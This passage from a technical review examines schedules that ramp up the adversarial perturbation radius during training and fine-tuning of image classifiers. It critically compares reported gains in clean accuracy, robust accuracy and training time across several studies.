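| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Small network, MNIST | 2.2 | 1.9 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

Delayed training took 36% to 47% less time on the CIFAR datasets, and robust accuracy never fell. The saving follows from how long the clean phase lasts and how much cheaper its epochs are:

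$$\text{share of time saved} = \frac{S}{N}\left(1 - \frac{c_{\text{clean}}}{c_{\text{adv}}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of epochs, and $c_{\text{clean}}$ and $c_{\text{adv}}$ are the times for one clean and one adversarial epoch. For the wide residual network, 155 clean epochs take 2.2 hours and 155 adversarial epochs take 14.7 hours. A saving of 47% therefore implies a switch at about epoch 86. If training used a single-step attack, an adversarial epoch would take roughly twice as long as a clean one, and the same switch would save only about 28%.

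The gains in accuracy are less convincing than the savings in time. Gupta and colleagues report no standard deviations or AutoAttack results. Their fixed-radius ResNet-18 scored 37.0% under ten-step PGD, over 16 points below the one Pang and colleagues trained. With such a weak baseline, the 3.4-point gain may reflect less overfitting during a shorter adversarial phase, as with Liu and colleagues' long ramp.

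The results with early stopping fit this only in part. Stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate raised the fixed-radius ResNet-18 to 40.6%, and the advantage of delayed training shrank to half a point. On ResNet-50, delayed training scored slightly lower than fixed-radius training (41.6% against 42.3%). But on the wide residual network, its advantage grew from 1.2 points to 4.4 (53.6% against 49.2%). The stopping rule used the loss on clean test images, so both methods got some help from the test set.

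Early stopping also increased the savings. The wide residual network took 4.1 hours with delayed training and 10.9 without it, a reduction of 62%. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of epochs instead, delayed training saved 28% of the time and raised robust accuracy by almost two points. These savings do not count the runs they used to tune $W$ and $D$.

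## Effects when fine-tuning a pretrained model

The largest measured effects of a radius schedule come from fine-tuning. A residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 learns well enough at a fixed radius of 8/255, but a pretrained network fine-tuned on a new task at a fixed radius may hardly learn the task, even on clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues documented this failure and designed their two-hinge ramp to prevent it.

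The fine-tuning experiments start from a non-robust pretrained network, the kind most people would download. Public repositories hold few robust networks because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute. The trainer keeps the pretrained part, called the backbone, adds an output layer with random weights for the new classes, and trains all the weights on the new dataset. Adversarial training with a fixed maximum perturbation radius is the standard way to make the resulting network robust.

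### Learning that starts late

Ngnawé and colleagues first fine-tuned two transformers, ViT-Base and Swin-Base, on five datasets without a schedule, using fixed radii from 1/255 to 9/255. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy was below 5%. They call this shortfall suboptimal transfer.

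Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but here it also delayed learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out validation images rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed radius, it can stay near zero for much of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues define the start of learning as the first epoch in which validation accuracy exceeds 5%. At a radius of 4/255, this was around epoch 10 on Caltech256, a collection of varied objects, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. The runs lasted 50 epochs, and some never passed 5%.

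The delay grows with the radius, and its correlation with the severity of suboptimal transfer is above 90%. The evidence that the delay causes the suboptimal transfer is weaker than this high correlation implies, because both quantities come from the same accuracy curve. A network that never passes 5% accuracy has a long delay and poor final accuracy by definition. A hard task could also cause both the delay and the suboptimal transfer.

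A delay could do harm partly because the learning rate falls during training. The rate follows a cosine decay, so (ignoring its short warm-up) it is at half its peak by epoch 25 and about a third by epoch 30. A network that starts learning at epoch 30 has only 20 epochs left, with small and shrinking updates. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when they introduced adversarial examples after the first cut in the learning rate. Longer runs that keep the learning rate high until learning begins would show how much of the harm comes from the late start alone. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether there are other causes.

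When Swin is trained on Cars at a fixed radius of 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly falls for the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss stays nearly equal to it. Because the attack barely raises the loss, the network's predictions during this delay probably depend very little on the image, much like those of a constant classifier. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the clean loss drops quickly and the adversarial loss rises.

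The two-hinge ramp initially follows the same path as ordinary fine-tuning. Once the radius starts to rise, the adversarial loss falls and the clean loss increases only slightly. When the radius reaches its target around epoch 37, the adversarial loss is similar to that of fixed-radius training, but the clean loss is lower. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two methods reach different local minima. If so, the path has a lasting effect on the result, which cannot happen in the linear model of Feng and Paudice. But 50 epochs are too few to show that fixed-radius training would never reach the same clean loss.

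### Six backbones and five datasets

The main experiment compares the ramp with fixed-radius training for every combination of six backbones and five datasets, at both 4/255 and 8/255. Four of the backbones (ViT-Base, Swin-Base, ConvNeXt-Base and ResNet-50) were pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, come from CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together to match pictures with their captions. Caltech256 has 257 classes, most of which look quite different from one another. The other four datasets require finer distinctions, between 200 species of bird (CUB), 120 breeds of dog, 196 models of car and 100 variants of aircraft.

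The ramp's hinges are at epochs 12 and 37 of 50. The test attack is APGD with ten steps.

The fixed-radius results may be worse than a longer hyperparameter search would have produced. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by the clean accuracy of fixed-radius training and reused them for the ramp, which should favour the fixed radius. But the search was limited to 30 minutes, and a single fine-tuning run takes between 15 minutes and an hour. The search also used a variant of Hyperband, which stops unpromising candidates early. When learning doesn't start until epoch 25, such a search could easily discard settings that would have worked.

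### Expected robustness

Besides clean and robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues report a measure of their own. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon]} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon} \mathrm{Acc}_r \, dr$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_r$ is the accuracy under an attack of radius $r$. In practice, they attack the network at every multiple of 1/255 and join the results with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). For a target of 4/255 this gives

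$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_0}{2} + \mathrm{Acc}_1 + \mathrm{Acc}_2 + \mathrm{Acc}_3 + \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_4}{2}\right)$$

where the subscripts are in units of 1/255. Take two hypothetical networks:

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 62 | 51 | 40 | 61.25 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 57.25 |

For network A, the sum in brackets is 40 + 72 + 62 + 51 + 20 = 245, and a quarter of that is 61.25. Network B is more robust at the target radius, but A has the higher expected robustness because it is more accurate at every smaller radius.

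### Where the ramp helps

The effect of the ramp varies enormously between settings. The table gives results at 4/255 in per cent, with "fixed" for fixed-radius training.

| Backbone, dataset | Clean: fixed | Clean: ramp | Robust: fixed | Robust: ramp | Expected: fixed | Expected: ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70 | 73.80 | 4.80 | 32.00 | 6.11 | 53.75 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80 | 90.90 | 1.60 | 74.10 | 2.23 | 84.33 |
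| Swin, Cars | 60.20 | 84.70 | 29.70 | 43.20 | 44.74 | 66.41 |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 79.97 | 85.43 | 57.16 | 56.39 | 69.19 | 72.04 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 67.47 | 76.55 | 40.02 | 34.74 | 53.74 | 55.67 |
| ConvNeXt, Dogs | 68.90 | 78.39 | 31.61 | 26.31 | 50.61 | 53.19 |

On Aircraft, Swin is almost useless when trained at a fixed radius, but ramping up the radius produces a working classifier with some robustness. On Caltech256, Swin learns well at a fixed radius, and the ramp raises clean accuracy by 5.46 points while lowering robust accuracy by 0.77 points. The ramp lowers robust accuracy by more than five points for ResNet-50 on Caltech256 and ConvNeXt on Dogs.

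Averaged over the 30 settings, the gains are very large at both radii:

| Radius | Training | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Fixed | 38.2 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| 4/255 | Ramp | 76.2 | 36.0 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | Fixed | 19.4 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 8/255 | Ramp | 69.3 | 21.7 | 44.5 |

These averages combine two different groups of settings. At 4/255, fixed-radius training ended with less than 50% clean accuracy in 17 of the 30 settings. The ramp had higher robust accuracy in all 17, by 26 points on average. In the other 13 settings, fixed-radius training reached at least 56% clean accuracy, and it had higher robust accuracy than the ramp in nine of them. The ramp's average gain in this group was about one point, almost entirely from three settings: Swin and ConvNeXt on Cars, and the CLIP ConvNeXt on Caltech256.

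The ramp improves robustness mostly by preventing failed runs. Where a fixed radius works, the ramp usually lowers robustness slightly, but it raised clean accuracy in every setting. The CLIP backbones gain the most because they fail most often at a fixed radius. At 4/255, the CLIP ViT averaged 12.73% clean accuracy with a fixed radius and 73.77% with the ramp.

At 8/255, fixed-radius training fails more often, and the ramp nearly always gives better robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues write that it does so in 28 of the 30 settings, but their printed results show 27. The exceptions are Swin on Dogs and ResNet-50 on both Caltech256 and Dogs. The miscount may come from ResNet-50 on Dogs, where the two robust accuracies are 6.95% and 6.92%. Both are too low for a usable robust classifier. Even with the ramp, average robust accuracy on Dogs was only 8.59% at this radius.

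Results on Imagenette, a small set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, fit the late-learning explanation. The backbones were pretrained on these classes, so they have little left to learn, and fixed-radius training works well. At 4/255, the ramp raised Swin's clean accuracy from 97.15% to 98.62% and its robust accuracy from 85.07% to 85.48%. At 8/255, both accuracies rose by about three points.

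The ramp also helps ResNet-50, whereas Pang and colleagues found little benefit for residual networks trained from scratch. On Cars at 4/255, the ramp raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 4.20% to 70.00% and its robust accuracy from 2.90% to 19.30%. Convolution alone is therefore unlikely to explain the small gains in those earlier networks, which could already learn their task at a fixed radius.

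### Checks on the numbers

The large gains hold under AutoAttack, at least for Swin on Aircraft and Cars. The ramped networks lost 0.6 to 1.2 points of robust accuracy when Ngnawé and colleagues replaced APGD with AutoAttack. On Aircraft at 4/255, accuracy fell from 32.00% to 31.40%, so the ramp's robustness does not come from gradient masking. They did not run AutoAttack more widely because it takes at least four hours per network, compared with five minutes or less for APGD. They therefore did not use it on the settings where the ramp and the fixed radius score similarly, and a difference of a point or two there could change sign under a stronger attack.

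Ngnawé and colleagues do not report how much results vary between random seeds. They instead ran paired t-tests across the 30 settings, which gave a p-value of 0.00015 for robust accuracy at 4/255. The settings are not independent because they share backbones and datasets, and the test does not measure how much the result for one setting would change if the run were repeated.

For Swin on Cars at 8/255 with a fixed radius, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 13.20% in one place and 6.50% in another, which suggests that failed runs may vary quite a lot. Both numbers are far below the ramp's 78.00%, but variation of this size would matter in the closer comparisons.

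### The order of the radii

A ramp also lowers the average radius, which might be enough to explain the higher clean accuracy. The random schedule, which draws a new radius each epoch, is a good control because its expected average is half the target. The two-hinge ramp also averages exactly half the target. Its 25-epoch rise contributes the equivalent of 12 full-radius epochs and its final phase contributes 13, for a total of 25 out of 50.

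Ngnawé and colleagues compared the schedules for three backbones on three datasets. The table gives clean accuracy at 4/255, followed by expected robustness in brackets.

| Backbone, dataset | Fixed | Random | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.70 (6.11) | 30.10 (18.57) | 73.80 (53.75) |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 79.97 (69.19) | 83.45 (70.27) | 85.43 (72.04) |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.20 (3.49) | 43.10 (23.28) | 70.00 (43.44) |
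| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.80 (2.23) | 8.10 (5.92) | 90.90 (84.33) |

In all 18 comparisons across both target radii, the random schedule had higher expected robustness than fixed-radius training but lower than the ramp. A smaller average radius therefore helps, but the order of the radii matters more, especially on the harder datasets.

Unlike the random schedule, the ramp also ends with 13 epochs at the full radius. This could explain part of the ramp's advantage in robust accuracy. It cannot explain the difference in clean accuracy, since a smaller radius at the end should improve the random schedule's clean accuracy.

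The random schedule trains directly for expected robustness, yet it surprisingly scores lower on this measure than a ramp that ends by training only for the target radius. Its objective is more suitable, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. This supports the earlier explanation that large radii early in training cause the random schedule's poor results.

### Whether the measure favours ramps

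Expected robustness was higher with the ramp in all 30 settings at each radius, including those where robust accuracy fell. The measure may therefore simply reward clean accuracy.

If accuracy fell in a straight line as the radius grew, expected robustness would be exactly the midpoint between clean and robust accuracy. The real curves are close to straight, and at 4/255 none of the 60 reported values of expected robustness is more than three points from that midpoint. A one-point gain in clean accuracy therefore roughly cancels a one-point loss in robust accuracy. ResNet-50 on Caltech256 gained 9.08 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.28 points of robust accuracy, so its expected robustness rose by 1.93 points, about half the difference.

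Ngnawé and colleagues defend the measure as a more realistic threat model, in which an input may or may not have been altered. The uniform choice of radius is harder to defend, because an attacker who can use 4/255 without being noticed has no reason to stop at 1/255. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions may suit other applications.

A simpler model assumes that a share $q$ of inputs is clean and that an attacker alters the rest at the full radius. Accuracy is then

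$$q \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} + (1-q)\cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}$$

For ResNet-50 on Caltech256, the ramp is better if $9.08\,q > 5.28\,(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of inputs that are ordinary images, so $q$ must exceed 37%. This is the highest threshold among the nine settings in which the ramp lowered robust accuracy at 4/255. For ViT on Dogs, the threshold is 23%. A system that receives mostly ordinary images would therefore do better with the ramp in all 30 settings, but one that is attacked on nearly every input would do better with a fixed radius in those nine.

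The choice of measure matters only in those nine settings. In the other 21, the ramp improves both clean and robust accuracy, so it is better under any weighting of the two.

### Backbones that are already robust

The ramp is much less necessary when the backbone has had adversarial pretraining. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the comparison with robust versions of four of the architectures on Aircraft, Caltech256 and Cars. The table gives the ConvNeXt results at 4/255.

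| Dataset | Backbone | Clean: fixed | Clean: ramp | Robust: fixed | Robust: ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Ordinary | 7.60 | 78.40 | 4.50 | 38.00 |
| Aircraft | Robust | 78.30 | 80.20 | 62.00 | 49.70 |
| Caltech256 | Ordinary | 83.27 | 89.41 | 61.54 | 61.45 |
| Caltech256 | Robust | 85.20 | 87.92 | 67.11 | 66.89 |
| Cars | Ordinary | 69.60 | 88.90 | 43.20 | 57.70 |
| Cars | Robust | 86.10 | 88.40 | 68.40 | 63.90 |

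With a fixed radius, the robust backbone learned all three tasks and gave the highest robust accuracy on each dataset. Ramping the radius instead raised clean accuracy by about two or three points. On Aircraft, it also lowered robust accuracy by 12.30 points, which outweighs the 1.90-point gain in clean accuracy.

The clean phase is a likely cause. Training on clean images for 12 epochs probably erodes the robustness that a robust backbone starts with before the radius begins to rise. An ordinary backbone avoids this loss because it starts with no robustness. A ramp that skips the clean phase, or one that starts well above zero, might suit robust backbones better.

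Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the ramp still improves expected robustness overall, but there are exceptions. For the robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255, the ramp lowered expected robustness from 62.22% to 57.07%. On Caltech256 at the same radius, it raised expected robustness from 65.50% to 69.35%, because clean accuracy rose six points and robust accuracy fell less than one.

Robust pretraining is not always necessary for a good result. On Cars at 4/255, the ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt with the ramp reached 74.10% robust accuracy, compared with 68.40% for the robust ConvNeXt at a fixed radius. The comparison is weak evidence about robust pretraining itself, because CLIP was pretrained on very different data, a huge collection of captioned web images. Still, a better ordinary backbone can sometimes make up for the lack of a robust one. On Aircraft, the same CLIP network was more than 11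 points behind the robust one.

### CLIP encoders and language models

Ngnawé and colleagues presented their results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Related studies of other kinds of fine-tuning support parts of their account, but mostly use different remedies.

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found early instability in a setting with no new task to learn. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's embedding (the list of numbers that its image network produces) with the embeddings of class names. To make the image network robust without losing this ability, an earlier method called FARE minimises

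$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\theta_0}$ is the original image network and $\phi_\theta$ is the one being trained. The embedding of an attacked image should stay where the original network put the clean image. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that clean accuracy dropped substantially at larger radii, such as 8/255 and 10/255, and that training was unstable at the start.

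FARE's loss is zero when $\epsilon = 0$ and $\theta = \theta_0$, so the network already does its job perfectly by that measure, and late learning of a new task cannot be the cause here. The large perturbations must instead be damaging what the network has learned, which is also how Ngnawé and colleagues explain the delay in their own runs. A clean phase would achieve nothing with this loss, because a loss of zero gives no gradient. A gradual ramp could still help, but the radius would have to change within an epoch, because training on the full ImageNet lasts only two epochs.

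The remedy in *LORE* is a constraint. The embedding of each clean image may not move far from its original position:

$$\big\| \phi_\theta(x) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2 \le \rho\, \big\| \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, an embedding may move by at most 32% of its length. A small second network sets a penalty for each image and learns to raise that penalty when the embedding exceeds the limit. With this constraint, clean accuracy stayed stable even at a radius of 10/255. The constraint applies throughout training, whereas a schedule protects the pretrained features only while the radius is small. The two could be combined.

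Many CLIP studies avoid the problem by using a very small radius. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work fine-tuned at 1/255, and extends the comparison to 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. A radius of 1/255 leaves little room for a ramp, although even that radius noticeably lowered clean accuracy for some of the backbones in Ngnawé and colleagues' study. *DAC-LoRA* (2025), which adapts CLIP to a new task from a few examples, comes closer to a schedule. It strengthens the attack gradually, using the convergence measure of Wang and colleagues to control the increase.

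For text, *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) uses a clean phase followed by a jump in the radius. An attacker cannot add a small number to a word, so the attacks perturb the embeddings that the language model computes from the words. Training starts with three ordinary epochs, followed by 10 to 20 epochs of one-step attacks at a constant radius, usually $10^{-4}$. In the notation of the two-hinge ramp, both hinges are at epoch 3.

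The gains that Cohen and colleagues report depend heavily on which weights they train. On a small subset of Banking77, a collection of customer questions to a bank, adversarial training raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With full fine-tuning, which Ngnawé and colleagues use, the average gain was 0.9 points. These averages cover clean text and text with replaced, deleted or swapped words, so they measure resistance to ordinary noise, not to a worst-case attack. Cohen and colleagues also keep the radius constant after the clean phase, so their results don't show whether a gradual rise would help a language model.

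## Choosing the length, peak and start of the ramp

A schedule needs up to four settings: the target radius, the epoch at which the ramp starts, the epoch at which it ends and, if the radius overshoots the target, the peak radius. The threat model fixes the target, but no theory gives values for the other three. Most authors choose them by convention, some use a grid search, and a few base them on a signal from the training run.

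### Conventions and borrowed values

*LipShiFT* (2025), which trains a vision transformer for certified robustness at a radius of 36/255, adapts its ramp from earlier work:

$$\epsilon(t) = \min\left(\frac{3t}{2T},\, 1\right)\epsilon_{\text{target}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the whole run, 500 epochs. The formula ends the ramp two thirds of the way through, at about epoch 333, but the accompanying description puts the end at three quarters. The schedule has no overshoot because the network only has to be robust at 36/255.

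A ramp length that works on one dataset may not suit a larger one. Debenedetti and colleagues got their best results on 100 ImageNet classes with a 20-epoch ramp, but chose 10 epochs for the full ImageNet. They reasoned that because the full dataset is ten times larger, the network would have seen enough easy images by then. A 10-epoch ramp on the full dataset shows the network five times as many images as the 20-epoch ramp did on 100 classes, and two epochs would have been enough to match it. They report no other ramp length on the full dataset, so we can't tell from the small gain there whether 10 epochs was a good choice.

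The best length can also depend on the training method. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes a grid search over peak strength and ramp length for perturbations of a network's weights instead of its inputs. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights in a harmful direction, the best ramp ended within the first 25% of training. With random perturbations, the best ramp took about 55% of training. These percentages may not carry over to image perturbations, but the difference between them is a reason to be wary of copying a ramp length from another method.

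### Lengths and peaks on CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues tested nine schedules and a constant cap on CIFAR-10, using 8% of the labels. In each schedule, the cap rises linearly to a peak of 8, 10 or 12/255 at epoch 50, 60 or 70, and is 8/255 for the rest of the 100 epochs. All ten settings use margin-based interpolation to give each image its own budget below the cap. The table gives the mean accuracy over three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

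| Peak (units of 1/255) | Epoch of peak | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, constant | None | 82.78 (0.25) | 56.02 (0.20) | 50.90 (0.22) |
| 8 | 50 | 83.71 (0.24) | 56.36 (0.15) | 50.70 (0.46) |
| 8 | 60 | 83.85 (0.31) | 56.34 (0.14) | 50.52 (0.21) |
| 8 | 70 | 84.52 (0.32) | 56.38 (0.02) | 50.51 (0.20) |
| 10 | 50 | 83.09 (0.28) | 56.15 (0.08) | 50.49 (0.20) |
| 10 | 60 | 83.39 (0.32) | 56.42 (0.17) | 51.00 (0.13) |
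| 10 | 70 | 83.31 (0.25) | 56.72 (0.02) | 51.21 (0.15) |
| 12 | 50 | 82.87 (0.30) | 56.44 (0.23) | 50.82 (0.15) |
| 12 | 60 | 82.62 (0.29) | 56.20 (0.17) | 50.91 (0.26) |
| 12 | 70 | 82.42 (0.23) | 56.76 (0.12) | 51.41 (0.16) |

For the schedules that peak at epoch 70, a higher peak improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Raising the peak from 8/255 to 10/255 increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.70 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.21 points. Raising it further to 12/255 increases accuracy under AutoAttack by only another 0.20 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 0.89.

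Some of these differences are too small to trust. For the linear ramp to epoch 70 and the constant cap, the standard deviations of clean and AutoAttack accuracy range from 0.15 to 0.32 points. With three runs per setting, a difference between two means must be nearly three standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The ramp to epoch 70 gains 1.74 points of clean accuracy over the constant cap, about seven standard errors, but its loss of 0.39 points under AutoAttack is only about two. The gain of 0.31 points from the 10/255 peak is also about two. The 12/255 peak gains 0.51 points, just over three standard errors, but it is the best of nine schedules with noisy results, so this gain is likely to be an overestimate.

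The evidence for the trade-off itself is much stronger. The schedule with the 12/255 peak at epoch 70 has 0.90 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the linear ramp and 2.10 points lower clean accuracy, and both differences are at least six standard errors. Evaluating with PGD-20 alone would have hidden this trade-off. All nine schedules beat the constant cap under PGD-20, but only four do under AutoAttack, one of them by 0.01 points.

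Reaching the peak radius later also helped, but the benefit varied with the size of the peak. Moving the end of the linear ramp from epoch 50 to 70 raised clean accuracy by 0.81 points, with no clear change under AutoAttack. With peaks of 10/255 and 12/255, the same change raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.72 and 0.59 points, respectively. The best results came from the latest epoch tested, so ending the ramp after epoch 70 might work better, but Ye and colleagues did not test this.

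For their main CIFAR-10 experiment with the RST loss, they chose the compromise, a peak of 10/255 at epoch 70. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, they moved the same peak to epoch 60 and reported no grid for either dataset.

### Starts and ends in fine-tuning

Ngnawé and colleagues varied both hinges of their schedule in 50-epoch runs of Swin on Cars. In the table, "start" and "end" are the epochs of the two hinges, so training uses a fixed radius when both are zero. "Expected" is expected robustness, the average accuracy over all radii up to the target.

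| Start | End | Clean, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Expected, 4/255 | Expected, 8/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.20 | 6.50 | 45.89 | 4.49 | 31.90 | 3.20 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.70 | 36.20 | 54.19 | 21.47 | 40.20 | 10.50 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.40 | 63.30 | 63.41 | 43.34 | 44.70 | 21.80 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.30 | 75.40 | 63.95 | 49.33 | 40.30 | 19.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.20 | 4.20 | 47.26 | 3.26 | 29.50 | 2.40 |
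| 5 | 12 | 78.40 | 68.00 | 64.95 | 47.06 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.10 | 74.80 | 66.64 | 52.54 | 48.60 | 26.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 84.50 | 80.30 | 63.32 | 51.58 | 35.90 | 18.00 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.00 | 78.10 | 67.09 | 55.06 | 47.30 | 26.60 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.70 | 78.00 | 66.41 | 53.57 | 43.20 | 23.50 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.80 | 81.10 | 63.25 | 51.79 | 35.80 | 16.60 |
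| 25 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 37 | 84.00 | 78.40 | 64.61 | 51.51 | 39.50 | 21.00 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.30 | 81.00 | 57.46 | 46.94 | 24.80 | 12.10 |

Switching abruptly from clean to adversarial training can ruin the network. When the radius jumps straight to 4/255 after 12 clean epochs, validation accuracy falls to its starting level and never recovers. Clean accuracy ends at 1.90%, compared with about 0.5% for guessing among the 196 classes. Jumping to 4/255 at epoch 5 does much less harm, with clean accuracy ending at 64.20%, but jumping to 8/255 at that epoch leaves clean accuracy at 4.20%.

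The falling learning rate may explain why the network cannot recover. With a fixed radius of 4/255 on Cars, a network takes about 25 epochs to start learning. If a network that collapses at epoch 12 needs as long to recover, it would start learning again at about epoch 37, when cosine decay has cut the learning rate to 16% of its peak. After a jump at epoch 5, it would start learning again at about epoch 30, when the rate is still about a third of its peak. Gupta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR, and these tolerated a jump to 8/255 as long as it came before the first cut in the learning rate.

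Ngnawé and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the grid to how steeply the radius rises, but a clean phase seems to matter too. At 4/255, training without an attack for five epochs and then ramping from epoch 5 to 12 gives 10.70 points more clean accuracy and 8.00 points more robust accuracy than ramping from epoch 0 to 12, even though the ramp is steeper.

Ending the ramp late greatly reduces robust accuracy. When the ramp starts at epoch 12, moving its end from epoch 30 to 50 lowers robust accuracy at 4/255 from 47.30% to 35.80% and raises clean accuracy by only 1.80 points. When the ramp ends at epoch 50, delaying its start from epoch 12 to 25 lowers robust accuracy by a similar amount, 11.00 points, without improving clean accuracy.

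The grid contains a better schedule than the one in the main experiments, which runs from epoch 12 to 37. Ending at epoch 30 instead raises expected robustness from 66.41% to 67.09% at 4/255 and from 53.57% to 55.06% at 8/255. Robust accuracy also rises, by 4.10 points at 4/255 and 3.10 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy falls by 1.70 points at 4/255 and hardly changes at 8/255.

The smaller differences are hard to judge without results from repeated runs, and the fixed-radius baseline differs between tables in the same paper. At 4/255, its robust accuracy is 31.90% in the grid and 29.70% in the main results. Its clean accuracy is 60.20% in both, so the two evaluations may have attacked the same network and obtained different results. At 8/255, the clean accuracies differ too. The baseline's expected robustness at 4/255 differs by 1.15 points between the tables, which is more than the 0.68-point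 difference between ending at epoch 30 and at epoch 37. The differences in robust accuracy are larger and agree at both radii, so they are better evidence for ending earlier.

### How epochs 12 and 37 were derived

Ngnawé and colleagues measured their two hinges on Swin fine-tuned on Aircraft rather than taking them from this grid. That combination was the worst case of suboptimal transfer in their preliminary experiments. They used the same values for every other backbone and dataset.

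They started the ramp at epoch 12, about a quarter of the way through the run, because validation accuracy reached 90% of its final value at epoch 11. They kept the radius below its target until about epoch 37 because fixed-radius training took that long, on average, to begin learning.

Using the hardest case is cautious, but it probably makes the ramp too long for easier tasks. On Cars, learning starts at about epoch 25, so the same reasoning would end the ramp there, and the grid results do favour an end at epoch 25 or 30. On Caltech256, learning starts even earlier and the standard ramp often lowers robust accuracy slightly. A much shorter ramp might avoid that loss. Nobody has tested whether setting the end separately for each task works better, and doing so would also require a fixed-radius run on each task to measure the delay.

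### Starting the ramp automatically

A simpler way to adapt to the task is to start the ramp when clean validation accuracy levels off. The automatic scheduler of Ngnawé and colleagues trains at zero radius until this accuracy has changed by no more than 2% for 5 epochs, then increases the radius linearly until the end of training. The trigger uses only clean validation accuracy, so it requires no extra attacks.

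The table compares this schedule with the standard ramp from epoch 12 to 37, at a target of 4/255.

| Backbone, dataset | Clean: 12–37 | Clean: automatic | Robust: 12–37 | Robust: automatic | Expected: 12–37 | Expected: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 73.80 | 73.30 | 32.00 | 29.40 | 53.75 | 52.96 |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 85.43 | 85.63 | 56.39 | 54.18 | 72.04 | 71.29 |
| Swin, Cars | 84.70 | 84.20 | 43.20 | 38.40 | 66.41 | 64.30 |
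| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 78.40 | 79.10 | 38.00 | 31.60 | 59.40 | 56.61 |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech256 | 89.41 | 90.14 | 61.45 | 58.30 | 77.23 | 76.26 |
| ConvNeXt, Cars | 88.90 | 89.00 | 57.70 | 50.30 | 75.85 | 72.56 |

The automatic scheduler prevents the failures of fixed-radius training, which reached less than 8% clean accuracy on Aircraft with either backbone. But the scheduler's robust accuracy is lower than the standard ramp's in all 12 comparisons across both target radii, by an average of 4.4 points.

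The likely cause is that the automatic schedule keeps raising the radius until training ends and never holds it at the target. In the Cars grid, ramps that rose until the last epoch also had low robust accuracy. Combining the automatic start with an earlier end would be an obvious improvement, but Ngnawé and colleagues do not report such a schedule. The training loss could help determine when to end the ramp. For iterative adversarial training, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* recommends raising the radius only until the loss jumps.

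### Learning rate, checkpoints and tuning

Neither grid isolates the effect of the radius, because other settings change during the same runs. In the CIFAR-10 grid, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops at epochs 60, 70 and 90. If the factors Ye and colleagues give are multiples of the starting rate, the learning rate falls to 0.01, 0.001 and then 0.0005. The table shows how much of the training with a radius of at least 8/255 takes place at each of the two highest rates.

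| Schedule | Radius at epoch 60 (units of 1/255) | Epochs at 8/255 or above, rate 0.1 | Epochs at 8/255 or above, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.00 | 60 | 10 |
| Linear to epoch 70 | 6.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak of 10/255 at epoch 70 | 8.57 | 4 | 10 |
| Peak of 12/255 at epoch 70 | 10.29 | 13 | 10 |

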